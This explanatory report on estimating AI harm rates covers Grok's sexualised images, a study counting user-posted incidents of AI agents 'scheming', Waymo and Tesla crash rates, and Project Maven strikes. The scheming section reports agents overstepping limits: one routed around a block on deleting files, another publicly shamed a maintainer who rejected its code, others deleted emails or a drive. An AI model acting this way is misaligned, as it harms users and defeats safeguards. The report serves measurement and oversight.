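| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 Dec–1 Jan | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | One day's images | Early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3.0 million |

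#### Why the estimates differ

Chance explains almost none of the gap between 41% and 65%, because CCDH's random sample of 20,000 images has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The two totals, 4.4 million and 4.6 million, are also close.

Definitions explain more of the gap, because CCDH counted sexualised images of men, women and children, while the Times counted only those of women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women. If women made up the same share of CCDH's sexualised images, about 53% of its sample would be sexualised images of women, which would close half the gap.

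Classifier error could account for much of the rest. The Times counted an image only if both of its models flagged it. If each model caught 90% of the images it should, and their misses were independent, both would flag 81% of those images. With a specificity of 99%, correcting for these errors raises the Times's 41% to 50%. These error rates are illustrative, because the Times didn't publish its own, but they show why requiring two models to agree tends to give a low figure. heise online's *Analyses* combined the two results into one range, "between 1.8 and 3 million" deepfakes, although they count different things.

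Results also depend on when posts are collected. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, after X had added restrictions. Posts also disappear. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of CCDH's 101 images of children were still online on 15 January, so anyone who began collecting that day would have missed the other 72.

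The estimate for children is the least certain. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds to the uncertainty. The 101 images were 0.5% of the sample, so an automatic classifier with a specificity of 99.5% could have flagged that many by mistake. CCDH therefore needed to confirm these cases manually, and it did so, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*. Checking the flagged images removes false alarms but doesn't find images that the software missed.

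#### What the Grok estimates leave out

Nobody measured whether the images were consensual. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original pictures, as The Independent noted, so it could not tell altered photographs of real people from images Grok had invented. The OECD's incident monitor nevertheless describes all 3 million images as "non-consensual" in its entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026).

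The estimates also don't measure how often Grok's safeguards failed, because a refusal produces no image. If users had made ten million such requests, 3 million images would mean Grok had refused most of them. To estimate a failure rate, an analyst would have to sample requests and check Grok's reply to each one. Reuters did the first part of this, according to DW, by counting 102 requests to put people in bikinis during ten minutes in early January.

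Images that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website are also missing. X's January restrictions covered neither, so some of the abuse may have moved to places researchers could not see as the public share fell. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described such material on Grok's website. Individual finds show that the safeguards had gaps, but not how often they failed.

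#### How xAI and X replied

xAI and X did not respond to the Times. When the news agency AFP asked xAI about CCDH's findings, it got an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies", according to the copy of its story on LexisNexis. Musk had written on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. None of these statements gave a rival count, although xAI could have produced one from its own records.

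Platforms can also make this kind of research harder. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked a project on sexualised AI images by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. In 2023 X sued CCDH over how CCDH had collected data for an earlier study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

### Posts about misbehaving agents

Grok posted its images whether or not anyone found them shocking. Most AI agents work in private, so outsiders see what they did only if a user shares it. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched X for posts where users did this. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project.

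Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that an AI system's users or developers do not share. The study counts "scheming-related" incidents, which need only be covert or contrary to what people wanted. In one example, an agent noticed it was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them.

The study reduced its collection of posts in four stages.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
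| Posts matching the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick screen | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The search selected posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or shock, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, then discarded the clearly irrelevant posts. The paper's abstract calls the remaining 183,420 posts "transcripts", but many of them only discuss scheming or contain weak evidence.

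Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, then read each post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of misbehaviour for which ordinary explanations were less plausible. Claude's instructions were to choose the lower score and assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. The highest-scoring incident, at 8, involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a blog post shaming the volunteer who rejected it.

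Finally, Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged posts about the same event. This step mattered because 112 posts were about a single agent that had deleted a user's emails. It also introduced some errors. They counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although the paper describes two as later reports of events already on the list and one as a round-up of several products' failures.

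#### How accurate was the scoring?

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude scored 0.77 with their consensus. But the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, and an agreement score does not give the sensitivity or specificity needed for the correction.

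Specificity matters a great deal here because only 895 of the screened posts, or 0.5%, scored 5 or more. If Claude gave such a score to one in 200 posts that didn't deserve it, it would produce about 900 false positives, enough to account for all 895. A test on 52 posts cannot rule out an error rate ten times that high. Given how strict the instructions were, most of the 895 posts probably deserved their scores, but the test doesn't show this. If experts read a random 200 of them, they could estimate the share of false positives to within about seven percentage points.

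Even a genuine post may not show scheming. Google's Antigravity coding tool wiped a user's entire drive after being told to clear a cache, which could have been a misunderstanding. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that limited ability might explain the most harmful incidents better than scheming does. An analyst can count these cases when estimating how often agents destroy data, but not when estimating how often they deceive people.

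### Does the rise in posts mean agents got worse?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month (12 October to 12 November 2025) and 319 in the last (9 February to 12 March 2026), a 4.9-fold rise. For comparison, posts that passed the quick screen rose 1.7-fold, and posts negative about AI in general rose 1.3-fold.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the Observatory's later counts, which totalled 1,664 incidents by 9 August.

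| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Oct–12 Nov 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 Feb–12 Mar 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 Aug 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

News articles in August, such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), reported that incidents had nearly doubled in a month, but June was a low point. The August record was only 8% higher than the Observatory's previous peak of 10.5 a day in March, and almost all of the growth since October had happened by then. In September, InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reported that the share of incidents with more serious consequences had also risen.

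The number of incidents that reach the Observatory depends on how much people use agents, how often agents misbehave, and how likely users are to post good evidence when they do. The growth in these three factors must multiply to 4.9, the growth in incidents. If users became 1.7 times as likely to post, in line with the growing discussion of scheming, then use and misbehaviour together grew by a factor of about 2.9.

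| Growth in use of agents | Implied change in misbehaviour per use |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 times as frequent |
| 2.9-fold | No change |
| 5-fold | About 40% less frequent |

The use of agents clearly grew. OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released models better suited to running as agents during the study. A fivefold increase in use in five months is plausible, so the data are compatible with agents having become safer. If use kept growing during the flat period from March to August, misbehaviour per use fell, unless people had grown tired of posting about it.

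The comparison with discussion of scheming is also an imperfect control for attention. Much of that discussion may come from people who have never run an agent, so it may not track how often users take a screenshot when their agent deletes a folder. Users might have become much more likely to do so after the story about the deleted emails spread. But if real incidents caused some of the extra discussion, dividing by 1.7 removes part of a real rise in incidents.

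Two other explanations are weaker. Chance is very unlikely, since the statistical tests in the paper give odds of far less than one in a billion. A constant rate of false alarms would not produce the rise, because false alarms would grow only as fast as the screened posts. If 40 of the first month's 65 incidents were false, about 69 of the last month's 319 would be too, and the genuine incidents would have risen tenfold. (False alarms could still have become more frequent if later posts contained more technical screenshots that Claude found hard to judge.)

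### What would turn the counts into a rate

To calculate a rate, an analyst needs separate estimates of the exposure, meaning the number of tasks agents carried out in each period, and the recording probability, meaning the share of incidents that lead to a post the search can find. A survey could help estimate the recording probability by asking a random sample of people who use agents whether one had acted against their instructions in the past month, and whether they had posted evidence on X. If one in 50 incidents led to a post that the search could find, the 319 found in the last month would represent about 16,000. If agents carried out 100 million tasks that month, the rate would be 0.016%. The survey would have to be repeated, because a rise in posting from one in 100 incidents to one in 50 would double the count even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

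The companies have better data. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by the two companies' models. The Observatory had found 1,664 by August. Dividing the Observatory's count by the companies' count wouldn't give a recording probability, because the companies' count may include tests and training runs as well as ordinary use. The sources could be compared if the companies published how many episodes occurred during customer use, using the Observatory's definition. The Observatory has called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents.

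An outsider could also look for agents whose work is public by default, as Grok's images were. The agent in the matplotlib case proposed a change to a public project, where anyone can see both the changes maintainers accept and those they reject. A random sample of agents' proposals to such projects would include the uneventful ones and so give a rate directly. That rate would apply only to public programming work by agents that can be recognised as agents, and it would miss anything an agent did on its user's own computer.

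## Estimating how often a closed system is used

Companies rarely publish how much people use their products, so AI agents are not the only systems whose exposure is unknown. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. To solve it, an analyst has to decide what counts as one opportunity for harm and then find out how many there were.

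### Choosing the unit

Santoro's main example is AI in hospitals. The unit could be a single model output, a decision a clinician makes with AI advice, or a patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital uses AI in treating 5,000 patients. The software produces 200 outputs per patient, clinicians respond to four of them, and ten patients come to harm.

| Unit | Opportunities | Harm rate |
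|---|---|---|
| Model output | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI-assisted decision | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Patient encounter | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |

The vendor could correctly quote the first rate, and a patients' group could correctly quote the third. The rate per output is also easy to lower without making anyone safer. If the software recalculates its risk scores every hour instead of every four hours, it produces about four times as many outputs, so the rate per output falls by about three quarters even though the same ten patients are harmed.

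An outsider will usually have to measure use in patient encounters, which are the easiest unit to approximate. As Santoro explains, hospital IT systems can't trace which output contributed to a patient's outcome, and most health records do not flag the decisions that AI informed. However, a count of encounters will include many in which the AI hardly mattered.

A chatbot's rate of harm depends on whether it is measured per user or per message. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, reported that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If 18,000 of those users were harmed each week, the weekly rate would be about one in 39,000 users, or one in a million messages.

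Counting the organisations that have a system doesn't measure how often they use it. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes.

### What the law reveals about driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-measured case, because miles are an obvious unit and US law requires companies to report crashes. Santoro writes that the denominator problem largely does not exist for them, which is too generous. California keeps records of autonomous miles, but no national rule requires companies to report them. Among the companies running driverless cars, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how often the others' vehicles crash. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research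 body that car insurers fund.)

The national crash reports come from a standing order that the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, issued in 2021. A company must report a crash if the automation was on within 30 seconds of it. At first the order covered any physical contact, however slight. Since 16 June 2025 it has had a damage threshold, closer to the one at which human drivers must report a crash to the police. Companies can black out the written account of a crash as confidential business information.

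The raw reports need a lot of filtering. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and had 977 incidents after removing duplicates. They excluded about a quarter of these because they took place off public roads, happened while a person was driving or were not really crashes. The researchers then read the accounts of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, or 22%. Comparing all 1,692 records with police reports of human crashes would therefore overstate the number of driverless crashes more than tenfold.

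### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It publishes the mileage for each city and identifies the federal reports it counted, so outsiders can redo its calculations. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected for human drivers.

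The human crash rate takes more steps to calculate than Waymo's own. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68 to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

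Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it has to count human-driven cars the same way. Nationally, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

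#### An independent check

Teoh and colleagues instead counted the Waymo crashes they had judged serious enough for a police report. They compared these with human crashes from the whole urban area around each city and did not correct for unreported ones. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

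The table compares the two analyses city by city. Its middle column shows the human injury rate from Teoh and colleagues divided by 0.68 to include unreported crashes.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues | With unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
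| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

Phoenix and Los Angeles match almost exactly. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high, probably because its cars work mostly in the dense centre, where people crash more often than in the suburbs. A higher benchmark there is reasonable, but it strongly affects the overall result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,023 crashes expected of human drivers. Using 1.87 for San Francisco would make Waymo's overall reduction 71%. Its cars still crash much less than people do, but the percentage depends on which drivers Waymo uses for comparison.

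Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody inside, which has fewer people to injure however it drives. The crash rate also depends on whether miles driven empty are counted. If the cars drove empty for about the same share of their miles, dividing all 64 crashes by only the miles with a passenger would give about 2.5 crashes per million miles, roughly 40% below the human rate instead of 68%.

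The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo's cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The insurers' trade group NAMIC wants more evidence before its members price automated miles differently. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the group is asking for data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims.

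### How much can a small count show?

Waymo's figure for the worst crashes rests on very few events. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and Waymo's cars had three. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. For a count of $k$, the exact 95% interval for the expected number is

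$$\tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.025}(2k) \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.975}(2k+2)$$

where $\chi^2_q(d)$ is the point below which a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom falls with probability $q$. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. (When $k$ is zero, the lower limit is zero.)

| Events counted | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 24 | 15.4 to 35.7 |
| 182 | 157 to 210 |

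Three crashes are therefore compatible with a long-run average of up to 8.8 over the same distance. That is 15% of the 58 crashes expected of human drivers, so if the human benchmark is right, the reduction is at least 85%.

A count of zero has a simpler rule. If the chance of an event is $p$ on each of $n$ trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This falls to 5% when $pn = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. With no events in $n$ trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is thus about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. An auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors can say that the error rate is probably below 1%. (The table gives 3.7 for a count of zero because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit.)

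Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three cities, because it had none there.

| City | Million miles | Human rate per million | Upper limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The evidence is strong in Los Angeles and borderline in Austin. In Atlanta, the cars could be more dangerous than human drivers and still have had no serious crash in that distance.

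#### Deaths

Deaths take far longer to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, it has to drive

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% either way takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

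Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the first figure, but the required mileage depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets. A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than that. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

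These calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging system. If a software update changes how the cars drive, miles driven before the update are weaker evidence about the cars now on the road.

### Reconstructing Tesla's mileage

Tesla began running driverless taxis in Austin in June 2025, at first with a safety monitor in each car. Electrek (2026) reported in March that Tesla did not disclose its monthly mileage or how often monitors had stepped in, and that it had blacked out its account of every crash. Tesla later released the accounts of its first 17 crashes, according to *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor.

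Outsiders have had to estimate the mileage from Tesla's presentations to investors. Electrek read about 500,000 miles off a chart for November 2025, which works out to one crash every 55,000 miles, given nine crashes. Fortune (2026) gave 700,000 miles for the same month, which would be one every 78,000 miles with the same nine crashes. Extending the trend to mid-January gave 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles, given 14 crashes.

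The latest figures come from a newsletter critical of Tesla. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 24 crashes of robotaxis without a safety monitor in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026. That is about 12 crashes per million miles, with a Poisson interval of 8 to 18. The count excludes another 19 crashes that happened with monitors on board.

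How bad this looks depends on the human benchmark.

| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Tesla's rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Police-reported, counting vehicles, whole country | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Police-reported, counting vehicles, Austin without freeways | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions, one per 229,000 miles | 4.4 | 2.7 |
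| One per 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes | 5.0 | 2.4 |

News reports used the first benchmark to say that Tesla's robotaxis crashed eight or nine times as often as human drivers. That benchmark seems to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles, since 5.9 million crashes in 3.2 trillion miles is one per 540,000 miles. This mismatch alone nearly doubles Tesla's apparent crash rate relative to human drivers.

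Tesla's reports also include crashes that a human driver would not report to the police. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, November 2026) lists contact with an SUV at 0.4 miles an hour and a pothole hit at 5. If 22% of the 24 crashes were worth reporting to the police, the same share as at the companies Teoh and colleagues studied, Tesla's rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, a quarter below the human rate for Austin. That adjustment is probably too generous, because Tesla launched its service a week after NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting, so its reports should contain fewer trivial crashes. Tesla's crash rate in Austin is therefore between 0.8 and 3.4 times the human rate, before allowing for chance. Reading the accounts of the 24 crashes would narrow that range more than data from another million miles would.

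#### Are the robotaxis getting worse?

The fleet was growing fast while driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, a rise that Motorhead treats as a decline in safety. In July, Tesla said its fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). On these figures, the fleet had nine crashes in roughly its first 400,000 miles and 15 in the next 1.6 million, so the rate fell from one crash every 44,000 miles to one every 107,000.

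The improvement is only as reliable as the mileage figure. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported a total of one million unsupervised miles in September, so the fleet would have had to drive almost another million miles by the end of the month to reach Motorhead's figure. If the true total was 1.5 million, the overall rate was 16 per million miles instead of 12. The claim of "zero notable incidents" uses a category that the federal rules don't have, and Tesla had reported six driverless crashes from May and June alone.

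Readers can also mistakenly infer a rate from crash reports. Loynds notes that every takeover by a remote operator in the reports ended in a collision. This is expected, because a takeover that goes well produces no crash report.

#### Crashes that telemetry misses

Tesla also sells driver-assistance software, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which customers have to supervise. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports that Tesla says Full Self-Driving is ten times safer than human drivers and that US senators have asked for proof. Tesla knows the mileage, but its count of crashes may be incomplete.

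When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it found that Tesla's telemetry, the data that cars send back to the company, mostly captured crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. If an analyst divided Tesla's crash count by miles driven and compared the result with the rate of all police-reported human crashes, Tesla's cars would look more than five times safer than they were. The analyst can avoid this error by comparing airbag crashes in Tesla's cars only with human crashes in which an airbag deployed.

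Reports to the regulator add cases that the public had not linked to the software. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, found 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. Calculating a crash rate from such counts also requires the mileage for the same period, preferably split between city streets and highways. City streets made up 36% of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 safety report and 42% a year later, according to Motorhead. Cars crash more often per mile in cities, so the overall rate could rise even if the software drove as well as before on every kind of road.

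### Substitutes when use is secret

Most closed systems have no equivalent of a mileage chart, so an outsider has to look for something that rises and falls with use.

Stated user numbers are often the easiest to find, and the analyst multiplies them by an estimate of uses per person. ChatGPT's 18 billion weekly messages came to about 26 per user, and an analyst might use that rate for a rival chatbot. It would probably be too low for a companion app whose users talk to it for hours. Companies also choose whether to announce weekly or monthly users. Monthly totals are always higher, so comparing a weekly total with a later monthly one makes use appear to jump when nothing has changed.

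Surveys can estimate use without data from the company. Suppose 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen adults say they used a certain app last week. That is 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 3.1%, or between 2.5 and 6.1 million users in a country of 200 million adults. The total number of uses is less certain, because a few heavy users may account for most of it and the sample may include only two or three of them. Surveys fail when people don't know a system is involved. A patient can't say whether software screened a claim, for example, so the analyst would have to survey the insurer's staff instead.

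Web traffic estimates come from firms that track a panel of browsers and scale up the results to all users. The estimates show whether a site is growing, but not how many questions people ask, because one visit may contain one question or fifty. They also miss programs that call the model directly, which is how most AI agents work.

Procurement records show when a public body bought a system and what it paid. If a police force pays $2 million for searches at a known price of 50 cents each, it has bought four million searches. A flat subscription fee doesn't show how much a system was used, and neither does a spending ceiling, such as the roughly $1.3 billion limit the Pentagon set in 2025 for Palantir's Maven contract. The start date is often more useful than the price, because it rules out harms that happened before anyone had the system.

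Published totals of military strikes, such as the American totals for Yemen and Somalia, set an upper limit on how many strikes AI assisted. Dividing the number of harmful strikes known to have involved AI by the total number of strikes gives a minimum harm rate for AI-assisted strikes, because the number of AI-assisted strikes cannot exceed the total. The analyst needs other evidence to estimate what share of strikes used AI, and also has to check what the military counts as one strike.

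### From uncertain exposure to an uncertain rate

Researchers usually have to multiply these substitutes together, which also multiplies their uncertainty. If an app has one to three million users, and each uses it 10 to 30 times a month, the exposure is 10 to 90 million uses a month.

That uncertainty passes straight into the rate, because

$$\log(\text{harm rate}) = \log(\text{harms}) - \log(\text{exposure})$$

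Suppose an analyst has a complete list of 20 harms and knows only that the system made between 100,000 and one million decisions. The rate is then between 20 and 200 harms per million decisions. The 95% Poisson interval for 20 events, 12 to 31, adds much less uncertainty. Taking the worst case for both gives a range of 12 to 309 per million. If the two errors are independent and the range for the number of decisions is also a 95% interval, the combined interval is narrower, and its upper end is about 12 times its lower end. A larger count of harms would not help much. With 80 harms, the Poisson interval would run from 63 to 100, but uncertainty about the number of decisions would still leave a tenfold range.

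A better estimate of how often the system is used would therefore help more here than a longer list of harms. If a survey or a leaked contract narrowed the number of decisions to between 300,000 and 600,000, the estimated range for the 20 harms would shrink to between 33 and 67 per million decisions, again before allowing for chance.

Even a wide range can be enough to answer some questions. For example, a system that causes between 12 and 309 harms per million decisions would meet a regulator's limit of 1,000 but exceed a limit of 5. The analyst needs a more precise estimate of exposure only when the limit falls inside the range. Comparisons over time can also be valid when the exposure estimate is bad, as long as it is wrong by the same factor each year.

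## Separating the AI system's effect from orders, operators and circumstances

Even with a good estimate of exposure, a harm rate combines the AI system's effect with the effects of orders, operators and circumstances. To separate them, an analyst has to estimate how many of the harms would have happened without the system. The analyst can't rerun a war without its targeting software, so they need a substitute for that comparison.

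The answer also depends on what the analyst counts. Suppose an army's staff pick 40 targets a month without AI and get six wrong. With AI they pick 100 and get ten wrong. The error rate falls from 15% to 10%, but the army now attacks ten wrong targets a month instead of six. Attacks on the 56 additional correct targets may also kill neighbours and family members, so the system can raise the death toll even if every target it adds is correct.

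A single strike may involve several AI systems. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional attack in which software flags a disused community centre, translates an intercepted text as "launching soon", matches the phone to a man called Christo and scores him seven out of ten as a likely enemy fighter. An analyst then has three minutes to review the evidence. If removing any one of these steps would have stopped the attack, each of them caused it, and assigning each system a percentage of the blame makes no sense.

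### Three ways to estimate what would have happened

The simplest design compares harm before and after people start using a system. It assumes that nothing else affecting harm changed at the same time and that the probability that harm is recorded stayed the same.

**Comparison with untreated places.** An analyst can relax the first assumption by finding a similar place that did not get the system. Suppose the share of strikes that harm civilians rises from 14% to 20% on a front where an army introduces AI, and from 12% to 16% on a front where it doesn't. Economists call the next step difference-in-differences:

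$$(20 - 14) - (16 - 12) = 2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The method assumes that without AI the two fronts would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. The method fails if commanders sent the AI to the front where they expected the fighting to get worse, or if the AI drew drones and analysts away from the other front.

**Staggered adoption.** If many places adopt the system at different times, the analyst can repeat the comparison for each. Outside events, such as changes of government, are then less likely to explain the results, because they would have to coincide with adoption in place after place. The method assumes that the timing of adoption is unrelated to how harm would have changed without the system.

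Using earlier adopters as the comparison can make a harmful system appear to reduce harm. Suppose a system adds two harmful strikes per hundred in its first two years and six per hundred after that, because people check it less over time. Front A adopts it in 2018 and front B in 2020. Between 2018–19 and 2020–21, the harm due to AI rises by two per hundred on B and by four on A. Subtracting A's rise from B's gives −2, as if the AI had made B safer. Comparing B only with places that have not yet adopted the system avoids this error.

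All three designs require the date people began using the system in each place. Contracts often give this date for a police force's gunshot detectors, but militaries may keep it secret for years. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (March 2026) dated the first major deployment of Project Maven, the Pentagon's computer-vision programme, to after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By November, Katrina Manson's book on Maven had dated its arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. An analyst using the Airwars article would have put more than four years of possibly AI-assisted strikes in the "before" period.

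### Project Maven in Somalia

The Somalia part of the investigation by Airwars and The Intercept is a before-and-after comparison. Shabibi's starting point was December 2017, when Manson says Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the full article, gives the counts in the first three rows below.

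| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum death count more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

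The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If "1 in 7" means nine of the 64 strikes and "more than 1 in 5" means 31 of the 153, the share rose from 14% to 20%. The 95% interval for that six-point difference extends from a fall of about four points to a rise of about 17. Reliably detecting a difference this small would take around 600 strikes in each period.

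Deaths per strike are even less stable, because one incident can kill many people. On 6 December 2017, a vehicle carrying al-Shabaab fighters exploded, reportedly killing five civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* notes that US Africa Command denied any strike in the area that day. If Airwars' minimum includes those five deaths in the "after" period and Maven arrived later that week, moving the incident to the "before" period would cut the rise in deaths per strike from 32% to about 5%. If the deaths are counted in the "before" period but belong in the "after" period, the corrected rise would be 72%.

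#### The new rules of 2017

The larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed in the same year. Strikes in Somalia had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. President Trump then declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities" and loosened those rules. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Shabibi says all these changes may have contributed to the rise.

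The timing suggests that the rules mattered a great deal. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* reports that Amnesty International dated the surge in strikes to April 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore contains about sixteen months under the old rules and eight under the new ones. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) lists cases of civilian casualties from October and November 2017, within those eight months.

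An analyst could hold the rules roughly constant by comparing only those eight months with the two years after Maven's arrival. The Intercept (2020) describes Airwars' Somalia archive as a searchable database with timelines, so an outsider could make this comparison. But the eight months contain only part of the 64 strikes, so the result would be even less precise than the six-point difference.

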